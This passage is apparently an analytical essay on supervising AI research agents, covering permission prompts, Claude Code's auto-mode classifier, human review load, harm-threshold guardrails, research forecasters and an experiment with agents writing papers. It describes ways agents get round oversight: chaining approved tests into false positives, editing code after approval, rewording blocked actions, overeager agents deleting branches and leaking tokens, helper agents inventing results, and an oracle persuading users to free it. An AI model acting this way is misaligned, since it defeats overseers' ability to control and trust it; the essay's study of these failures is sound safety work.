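Today's permission prompts differ from this proposal in an important way. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after hours of thought, and doesn't need to ask him each time. A prompt collects whatever answer a busy person gives in a few seconds. (MONA applies a similar idea during training.)

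Christiano also noticed that Arthur can take bad risks if Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Suppose Arthur can drive across a bridge or take a safe but slow detour. He thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh needs to use the whole scale. If he would give the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, and would give driving 1 on a sound bridge and 0 on a bad one, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. A prompt that offers only "accept" and "reject" has the same weakness as the all-or-nothing ratings, because it doesn't record how bad a mistake would be.

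### What approval can and can't stop

Approval works best against actions that are harmful on their own and look harmful to the person reviewing them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's log of incidents with Claude Code, its programming agent. Agents deleted remote branches of a project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a production database. Anthropic describes the agents as overeager, meaning they took initiative their users hadn't intended. Anyone who read the commands carefully could have refused them.

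A series of sound steps is harder to stop. Suppose an agent asks to compare the trained model with the original on one more subset of questions, and the researcher agrees because the test is properly designed. It asks again, and she agrees again. After 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one shows an effect where none exists is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

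Each step she approved was proper, but the agent can now report a false positive as a finding. If she had approved a plan instead, she would have seen all 20 tests together and could have asked for a correction for multiple comparisons.

Christiano foresaw a version of this when he wrote that an agent built from approval-directed parts is not the same as an approval-directed agent, because the whole may make decisions too subtle for the overseer to understand. He considered this an advantage because it allows the system to become more capable than its overseer, but it leaves a gap for anyone who relies on approval as a safeguard.

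An agent can also change work after it has been approved. Chen and colleagues address this by tying each approval to the exact code the monitor read. If an agent edits the code, it needs a new approval, and the evaluator scores only approved code.

Delegation from one agent to another causes a similar problem. When a Claude Code agent starts a second agent, the second one receives its instructions where a user's request would normally be, so everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while a task that no person asked for can still be recognised. In the Hugging Face attack, one of the agents mistakenly treated another agent's go-ahead as permission.

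### How often people say yes

Anthropic's engineers first reported that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97% in August. Most commands are harmless, and even a perfectly attentive reviewer would accept most of them, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of plans, probably because they read them more closely, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

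A test with known dangers is more informative. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would have run if the tester accepted. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

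An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. Using both together would have raised the total only from 937 to 943, because the classifier also blocked most of the commands that the testers blocked.

These testers were working on someone else's code with nothing at stake, and a researcher guarding her own data might read more carefully. Anthropic also built the classifier and was explaining why it would become the default. The low stakes may well explain the poor overall result, but they less easily explain why it fell by more than two thirds as the number of prompts grew.

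A laboratory can require a person to approve every action, but many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks off.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. Blockchain News reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that this share exceeds 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

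These two changes are consistent with each other, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer refuse an action at the prompt and can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Experienced users seem to be supervising the agent from a distance instead of approving each action.

Users may not have learned the right amount of trust. Manual approval was the default, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* points out, so some of the shift may be people changing a setting to suit themselves. People who last 750 sessions probably also liked the tool more from the start. The time that agents worked without a break rose steadily over the period instead of jumping with each new model, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* attributes this to several things, including growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product.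 None of these figures shows whether users interrupt at the right moments.

### Checking only the steps that matter

Claude Code's auto mode uses the third form of delegation, and the approver is usually a language model acting as a classifier. Claude can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder without approval, because version control can undo those edits. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and launching other agents, goes to the classifier.

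The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second re-evaluates that action, with reasoning, before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that an agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and requests input from a person.

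Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on a small sample of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but counted a loosely related request as permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

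Anthropic considers the 17% a great improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

A research group would have to draw the tiers differently. In programming, the dangerous steps are mostly the irreversible ones. In the sycophancy project, the agent might leave out 40 conversations that it considers badly written. Claude Code's rules would allow this without a check because it is a small, easily undone edit to a file inside the project, but the omission could determine whether the method appears to work.

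### One reviewer's hour

Approval slows research down in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose $n$ agents each work for $a$ hours on a step and then wait while a single reviewer spends $r$ hours on it. Each agent needs at least $a + r$ hours per step, and the reviewer can't finish more than $1/r$ steps an hour, so

$$\text{approved steps per hour} \le \min\left(\frac{n}{a+r},\ \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

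Suppose, for illustration, that each step takes 30 minutes of work and 10 minutes of review. One agent then completes 1.5 approved steps an hour. Four agents complete six, which fills the reviewer's whole hour, so a fifth agent adds nothing. Nine agents would finish 18 steps an hour without supervision but only six with one reviewer, and each agent would spend 90 minutes on a step: 30 working, 10 under review and 50 in the queue.

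Even six steps an hour is optimistic, because it assumes that steps arrive at regular intervals. If working and reviewing times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), the reviewer approves about 4.8 steps an hour from four agents, because sometimes there is nothing to review and at other times several agents are waiting.

The reviewer could raise the limit by examining only one step in five, still for ten minutes, or by skimming every step for two minutes. Either way, review would take an average of two minutes per step, and nine agents could finish up to about 17 steps an hour. Checking one step in five works if the rule for choosing steps finds the bad ones, while skimming works if the bad steps are obvious.

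The benefit can be estimated in the same way. Take 200 steps, of which 2.4% are bad. (This borrows the share of methods in which Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged cheating, though a method is not the same as a step.) About five steps are then bad. A reviewer who catches 80% of them misses

$$200 \times 0.024 \times 0.2 \approx 1$$

Without review, all five bad steps go through. With review, there is still a 62% chance that at least one does, assuming the errors are independent. The 200 reviews take 33 hours, or nearly nine hours for each bad step caught. That is well worth the time if a bad step would corrupt a dataset that the whole group depends on, but not if it would only waste half an hour of computing.

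The 80% catch rate is the most doubtful of these inputs. A reviewer who caught bad steps at the rate of Anthropic's testers would miss about four of the five bad steps. She would probably also spend much less than ten minutes on each step, so the group would get through more steps and might conclude that its approval process had become more efficient.

### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where something similar happened. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of their pull requests that were merged, meaning accepted by the company.

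Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Little changed when the target was announced. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further with use. After adjusting for company-wide changes in the same months, He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised each developer's output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

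Across the company, pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. People did more reviewing in total, but the number of pull requests grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 later. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

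The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that counting reversals misses many defects and gives little information about how easy the code will be to maintain.

Human review is harder to dismiss in research than in software, where an optimist could reasonably conclude that much of the old review was unnecessary. Faulty software tends to crash or annoy a customer, and then somebody reverses the change, but a wrong conclusion about whether a model is sycophantic may cause no visible trouble for months.

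*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers elsewhere also use AI to help them review code. Of those surveyed, 79% use it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% use it to decide which changes deserve attention. Interviews suggest that people adopt these tools because the volume of changes is growing, although the survey can't establish the cause. A person may therefore still approve a change while relying on another model's account of it.

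### Approval without understanding

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval means nothing if the approver doesn't understand the work. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower for accounts that run many agents. Comments per line are a rough measure, since AI-written code can be wordy and reviewers may discuss it elsewhere.

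They also observe that a company can keep people formally in charge without requiring them to understand the work. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. Under its definition of "leads", a person supervises, corrects and approves the output, but a researcher could do all of this by looking only at the final scores.

Their remedy is to test the approver. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a finished experiment and its conclusions, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They must know the design, code and process thoroughly, and the findings well. They don't have to explain a model's behavior in more depth than anyone in the field could. If they fail, work on the contribution and any release that depends on it stop until they can show that they understand it.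 Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release.

Audits take less work than approving every step because they cover only a sample. If nobody understands 10% of a team's contributions, an audit of 20 chosen at random has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The same audit would probably miss a single bad contribution among several hundred, so audits are better at detecting a general decline in understanding than isolated errors. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of being audited to help, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

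### Direction before and during the work

People can also influence an agent by telling it what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a language model to judge who made each decision. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

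Users who knew the subject succeeded more often. Sessions whose users appeared to be novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. Each instruction from an expert also led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. The comparison controls for the kind and estimated value of the task. But it relies on a model to interpret the transcripts, and it can't show whether anybody used the code.

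Direction can also come partway through a task. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote reports with citations on 50 complex questions and then revised them. When the agents had to find their own faults, scores changed by only −0.5 to +2.4 points out of 100. One round of feedback on research strategy, such as which topics to examine more deeply and what evidence to look for, raised scores by 8 to 15 points.

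A second round of feedback changed the three models' scores by −5, +1 and +4 points. The agents rewrote the whole report each time and lost things they had got right. In the second round, GPT-4.1 fixed 27% of its report's remaining faults but spoiled 24% of what had been satisfactory. More than half of the report was already satisfactory, so it got worse overall. A reviewer who asks for a correction may have to check the whole report again, and the ten-minute review in the earlier calculation doesn't include that time.

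The feedback came from a language model that had seen how each report scored against the marking scheme, and the revision was then marked against the same scheme. A human adviser would not have seen those scores, so the gain of 8 to 15 points may overestimate what a person's advice would add.

Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers tested how human direction affects research, and their results seem at first to conflict. In preliminary experiments, Wen and colleagues found that agents often did worse when people prescribed their workflow. Agents without a prescribed workflow could run a small test, analyse the data or start training whenever it seemed useful. Wen and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, so the finding is best read as a lesson from building the system.

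However, giving the agents different research directions helped. Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine agents in which each started from a distinct direction, and another team of nine without assigned directions. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. To see why, they sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and measured how evenly the ideas were spread, using the Shannon entropy

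$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. If nine agents all pursue different families, $H$ is about 3.2 bits. If six of them work on one family and three on another, it is 0.9, and if all nine choose the same family, it is zero. Without assigned directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The assigned directions kept them apart.

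Chen and colleagues tested much more specific guidance by giving the agents in each new run one of the 30 ideas that experienced safety researchers had written. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully before trying to improve on it, but they could abandon it after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better. These runs did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own starting point.

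These findings are compatible because the three kinds of guidance do different things. A fixed workflow prevents an agent from responding to what it has just learned. Broad directions leave each agent free to respond and keep the team from doing the same work nine times. No agent can easily divide up the work alone, but doing so may not take much expertise, and assigning directions at random from a list might work nearly as well. A specific idea only changes where a run begins, which may no longer matter much after a hundred or more attempts if the agent is free to change course.

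In Chen and colleagues' test, adding a researcher's idea at the start made no measurable difference. They also caution that this doesn't show human ideas to be useless. All of the agents, whether or not they were given one, had read a survey of methods that people had published.

The benchmarks may also explain why expertise helped in the Claude Code sessions but not in Chen and colleagues' study. A programmer who knows her subject can tell the agent what counts as finished and notice when the result is wrong. In the study, people had already made those judgments for every run when they chose and validated the benchmarks.

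## Can a predictor guide or veto an agent's work?

Human reviewers catch fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on, and the hours they can work limit how many agents a group can run. A predictor that takes no actions could do part of their job. It could estimate how much harm actions might cause and block the most harmful ones, forecast which experiments are worth running, or draft what a careful researcher would write.

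### A threshold on harm

Anthropic's August study already used a language model to accept or reject code. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proposed a veto based on an explicit probability. Developers first define a harmful event $H$, such as the loss of another team's data. Before the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, a predictor uses the data $D$ to estimate the probability of that event, and the guardrail blocks the action if

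$$P(H \mid s, a, D) > C$$

People choose the threshold $C$. Suppose the agent in the sycophancy project proposes 100 steps. Of these, 80 each have a 0.1% chance of causing harm, 15 a 1% chance and five a 10% chance. If the predictor gets every probability right and the risks are independent, the choice of $C$ has these effects:

| Threshold | Steps blocked | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
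| 20% | 0 | 53% |
| 5% | 5 | 21% |
| 0.5% | 20 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 100 | 0% |

Blocking the five riskiest steps reduces the risk by more than 30 percentage points. Blocking the next 15 gives up three times as much work and reduces the risk by about 13 points. The last 8% comes from steps that each have a one-in-a-thousand risk, and any threshold that removed it would stop the project.

Longer runs need stricter thresholds. To keep the total risk at 5% over 25 equally risky steps, $C$ must be about 0.2%. Over 1,000 steps, it must be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Checking a predictor's accuracy at that level would take tens of thousands of comparable actions.

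In their 2026 safety case for Scientist AI, the predictor without goals of its own, Bengio and colleagues use a different rule, which compares acting with abstaining. The guardrail blocks an action if

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{act}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{abstain}) \ge \theta$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate and $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This measures only what the action adds to the existing danger, in relative terms. An action that raises the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.02% scores 0.69, while one that raises it from 30% to 31% scores 0.05. With $\theta = 0.5$, the guardrail would block the first and allow the second, although the second adds a hundred times as much probability of harm. The rule also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. That fails if, for instance, the agent has deleted the old copy of a dataset and is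 about to write the new one.

### Averages and pessimists

Getting a trustworthy probability is harder. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts, the other members can outweigh the one who is right. If it always follows the most pessimistic member, it never underestimates the risk, but it may forbid nearly everything. The 2024 paper seeks a compromise in which the committee ignores pessimists whose theories fit the data badly.

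For example, suppose an agent wants to delete a folder of old models from a shared disk. After accounting for the evidence, the theory that nobody uses the folder has 90% of the weight, and under it the chance of harm is 1%. The theory that another team sometimes uses the folder has 9%, and under it the chance of harm is 50%. The theory that a running experiment depends on the folder has the remaining 1%, and under it deletion would certainly cause harm. The threshold is 10%.

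| How the guardrail estimates harm | Estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 6.4% | Allow |
| Theory with the largest product of weight and harm | 50% | Block |
| Worst plausible theory, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 1% | Allow |
| Worst plausible theory, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 50% | Block |
| Worst plausible theory, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 100% | Block |

In the last three rows, the guardrail tests each theory for plausibility. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it kept.

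Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee for each of the two cautious methods. The product rule eventually stops underestimating the true risk if the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, the theories are distinct, and the true theory is among them with a nonzero prior probability. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. An agent's observations also depend on what it has just done, so they are rarely independent in research.

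The plausibility rule doesn't need independent data. If the true theory has prior weight $P(\tau^*)$ and

$$\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is never below the true risk at any step. But this can require extreme caution. With 1,024 equally likely theories and 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, so a theory with one twenty-thousandth of the total weight can still block an action.

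### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of features, and the agent has to learn which features lead to higher rewards. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail at each setting.

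One guardrail used the true probabilities of an explosion, which a real guardrail would not know. Agents under this guardrail caused almost no explosions at strict thresholds but many at $C = 10\%$, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of causing at least one. Even perfect forecasts therefore don't help much if the threshold is too high for the length of the task.

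With the guardrail that averaged over theories, the agent caused no explosions at strict thresholds and many at loose ones, and it generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail. The guarantee applies only when $\alpha$ is close to zero, and at those settings the plausibility rule rejected nearly every action in this game, leaving the agent with almost nothing to do. With $\alpha$ close to one, the rule rejected little and usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple average.

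A real guardrail would also have to approximate the estimate with a neural network, because nobody can list every theory about a computing cluster, let alone calculate their exact weights. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the network's estimate. Even an agent that isn't looking for loopholes might keep trying after a refusal. If a guardrail wrongly passes 5% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that rewords a blocked action ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one version through. A limit on repeated refusals, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, would reduce this risk.

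Agents can also misread a favourable forecast. *AI Safety* treats a guardrail as one layer among several, but *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that relied on one for something the guardrail hadn't checked. While handling an appeal to restore a video, the agent consulted a predictive guardrail called SafePred, which returned a risk score of zero. The agent concluded that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead with its original action. This is a single case, but a research agent could make the same mistake by assuming that an experiment is correctly designed because it is unlikely to cause damage.

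### Forecasting which experiments will work

A predictor can also help avoid work that would be harmless but useless. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could tell in advance which of two research ideas would do better. For example, the model might read about two jailbreaking methods and predict which would do better on more benchmarks.

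The ideas and results came from conference papers. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers, all from before June 2024. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after that date. The system chose correctly 77% of the time, while leading models without the fine-tuning did about as well as guessing.

For the human comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs on five topics in language processing, including alignment. Five people judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

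| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, and the test included so few pairs that the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The comparison is stronger evidence that researchers find the task hard than that the system is good at it.

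Published results are also a favourable test, because both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, and papers usually report new methods that beat older ones. However, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy depended little on whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system prefer them, although the system slightly favoured longer descriptions.

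The most realistic test used 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair matched a new idea with its baseline, so always picking the baseline could also beat random guessing if most of the new ideas failed.

Taken at face value, 63.6% accuracy is still useful. A group that tries one idea from each of 100 pairs will pick the better one about 50 times if it chooses at random and about 64 times if it uses the forecasts. To match that without forecasts, the group would have to try both ideas in 27 of the pairs, which would take another 2,800 hours. At 77% accuracy, the saving would be about 5,600 hours. The saving would be much smaller in Anthropic's August study, because a method trained in half an hour and running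 the experiment was often easier than arguing about it.

The forecasts come without reasons, so a researcher who disagrees with one can't look for the faulty step. When Wen and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that smaller fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at this kind of forecasting, but it didn't measure how much the smaller models' forecasts help people or agents choose ideas.

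Both papers suggest using the forecasts as a reward for AI systems that generate ideas. This would be risky in alignment research because the forecasts concern benchmark scores. An accurate forecaster will give a high rank to a method that games the benchmark, and training would teach the generator to propose more such methods.

### Asking what a careful researcher would write

A predictor could write ideas instead of rating them. A user might give it the title and opening of a sycophancy test protocol by an expert who had a year to design it, then ask for the rest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, discusses a strategy of this kind, in which people use a powerful predictive model to generate plans for reducing existential risk from AI and then carry them out.

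The answer is only a prediction of what an expert would write, and the expert could be wrong. The model could also be a deceptive agent. Hubinger and colleagues pay particular attention to simulation risk, which arises because the most likely author of an extraordinary document may not be human. If the model assigns a high probability to a malign AI author, an accurate prediction will contain what that AI would have written.

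Suppose the model gives a 1% chance that a document like this comes from such an AI, which would produce a brilliant paper half the time. Humans would produce one only 0.1% of the time. Once the user specifies that the paper is brilliant, the probability that the AI wrote it is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 83\%$$

If the user asks for a merely competent paper, which humans would produce 30% of the time and the AI half the time, the figure is under 2%. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that asking for more means specifying something less likely, which adds simulation risk. They still think the method can do much better than hoping for good outcomes unaided, mainly when the model assigns a probability well under 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing.

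The method is therefore safest for ordinary careful work, such as listing the checks a good reviewer would make, and most dangerous for the breakthroughs people want most. Scientist AI would allow a further check because it separates what people say from what is true. A user could ask how likely a careful researcher is to say that a benchmark measures sycophancy, and then how likely the benchmark is to measure it. If the two answers differed widely, the user would have reason to re-examine the benchmark.

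### Does a predictor in a loop become an agent?

A script that keeps querying a predictor and acting on its answers can turn it into part of an agent. At each step, the script might carry out the action with the best forecast:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q(\text{success} \mid \text{do } a)$$

This system chooses actions for their consequences, so it is an agent by any ordinary definition. It can also cheat even when every forecast is accurate. In the sycophancy project, success might mean reaching a target score. The predictor might forecast a 40% chance of success from adding conversations in which the user is right, and a 90% chance from copying the style of the benchmark questions. Both forecasts could be correct, and the script would still choose to copy the benchmark.

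Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor itself still isn't pursuing the goal, which is in code that people can read and restrict. If a guardrail queries the same predictor about whether copying the benchmark would mislead the researchers, the predictor has no incentive to distort its answer to get the plan approved, whereas an agent trained to raise the score might. This is an advantage, but it depends on somebody thinking to ask the question.

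The reply also depends on how developers train and choose the predictor. Bengio and colleagues keep consequences out of the training reward, and they also forbid developers to choose between versions of the predictor based on what happens after people use its answers. Developers can add later observations to the data for a new training run, but only as evidence for the predictor to explain. A laboratory would break this rule if it tried five predictors on real projects and kept the one whose projects went best, even though most companies would consider that ordinary product testing.

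Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The 2026 safety case bounds the chance of this:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number directly. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that a proposed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too low, but a failed search wouldn't prove the value right.

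Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In their example, severe harm spreads across a mental-health chatbot's users only if its guardrail wrongly approves 10,000 separate messages. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one blind spot about slow psychological harm could cause all 10,000 errors. If that blind spot came from a gap in the data, even the ideal predictor would have it, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

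The reply is weakest on long runs, where a guardrail, like a human approver, can let through a harmful sequence of individually acceptable actions. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole sequence as a further condition that developers must check or assume, and their argument doesn't cover the safety of agents built on the predictor. They have a plausible answer to the charge that the predictor has hidden goals, but they haven't shown that the predictor and agent are safe together.

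Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If researchers fund only projects with a high predicted chance of success, and projects need funding to succeed, either a high or a low forecast could come true. In the 2026 design, the surrounding code, rather than the predictor, chooses between such self-fulfilling forecasts, using explicit criteria that people audit.

An older approach assumes the predictor is hostile and limits its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers a confined question-answering system that has the goal of escaping and might persuade its users to release it. The paper's low-bandwidth design lets the system choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. A veto suits this design because it has only two possible answers. But repeated questions weaken the protection, because 20 yes-or-no answers can form more than a million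 sequences, too many for people to check in advance.

### What existed by late 2026

By late November 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads research on Scientist AI, had published much more argument than experiment. Its research page listed one experimental paper, on whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activations, and no test of a Scientist AI guardrail, with or without a research agent. Its July statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents guarding other AI systems and speeding up research as expected uses, and proposes experiments to test the safety case's assumptions.

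Basic parts of the system were still under development. In *LawZero*, the mentoring programme MATS offered projects on estimating uncertainty and on the preprocessing that separates claims from facts. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale.

The forecasters tested on research ideas were ordinary language models with extra training. GPT-4.1 had already learned to please users before Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it, so the argument that a predictor has no stake in the result doesn't apply to their system. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start from an existing language model, although they say experiments with one could provide evidence about their approach.

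LawZero's immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio has said such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that this would take resources on the scale of today's leading models. A weaker predictor might still catch a dangerous file deletion, because the harm is easy to define. It would have much more trouble detecting a subtly biased experiment proposed by an agent that understands the research better.

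## Does limiting an agent make its conclusions trustworthy?

Sandboxes, approval prompts and guardrails mostly limit what an agent does. They do much less to ensure that its conclusions are right, because an agent can run a biased experiment without breaking any rule. In the sycophancy project, an agent could stay inside its sandbox, get approval for every step and report its scores accurately, yet conclude that the model has become candid when it has only learned to recognise benchmark questions. An experiment from 2026 illustrates the difference between limiting an agent's actions and ensuring that its conclusions are right.

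### Two well-behaved agents, two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, graphics processors and access to the open web. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers.

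The agents did the engineering themselves, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They also behaved fairly well. Kirgis and colleagues searched the code and logs and found no significant reward hacking. Both agents began with claims that would have made attractive papers and gave them up when their experiments failed. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. (One agent did save an access token in its code repository, and both ignored instructions about page limits and time for exploration.)

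The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The higher-scoring paper investigated whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality as a position in a "trait space" by changing the model's weights. The agent chose five traits, including cheerful and verbose, with no clear reason for the selection, and measured each mainly by counting words from an associated list. The reviewer, David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, pointed out that this could be circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words. The method also did no better than an existing one in a fair comparison, so the paper contributed little.

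The goal of the other paper was a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate after deployment. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from his own experience that those particular signals don't work, so the agent may well have got correct results and erred only in generalizing from them. The agent also proposed a detector that doesn't use the model's internals. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

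Both agents committed too early. The first planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The second ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on small or artificial datasets, with more than four days left. Both finished with over half of their model budget unused.

Each agent could send its draft to a copy of the model that acted as a referee. The referee never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the flaws that the human authors later raised, including the hand-picked traits, but mixed them with numerous minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Nguyen praised the resulting papers for being candid about their limitations, but the papers were still unsound.

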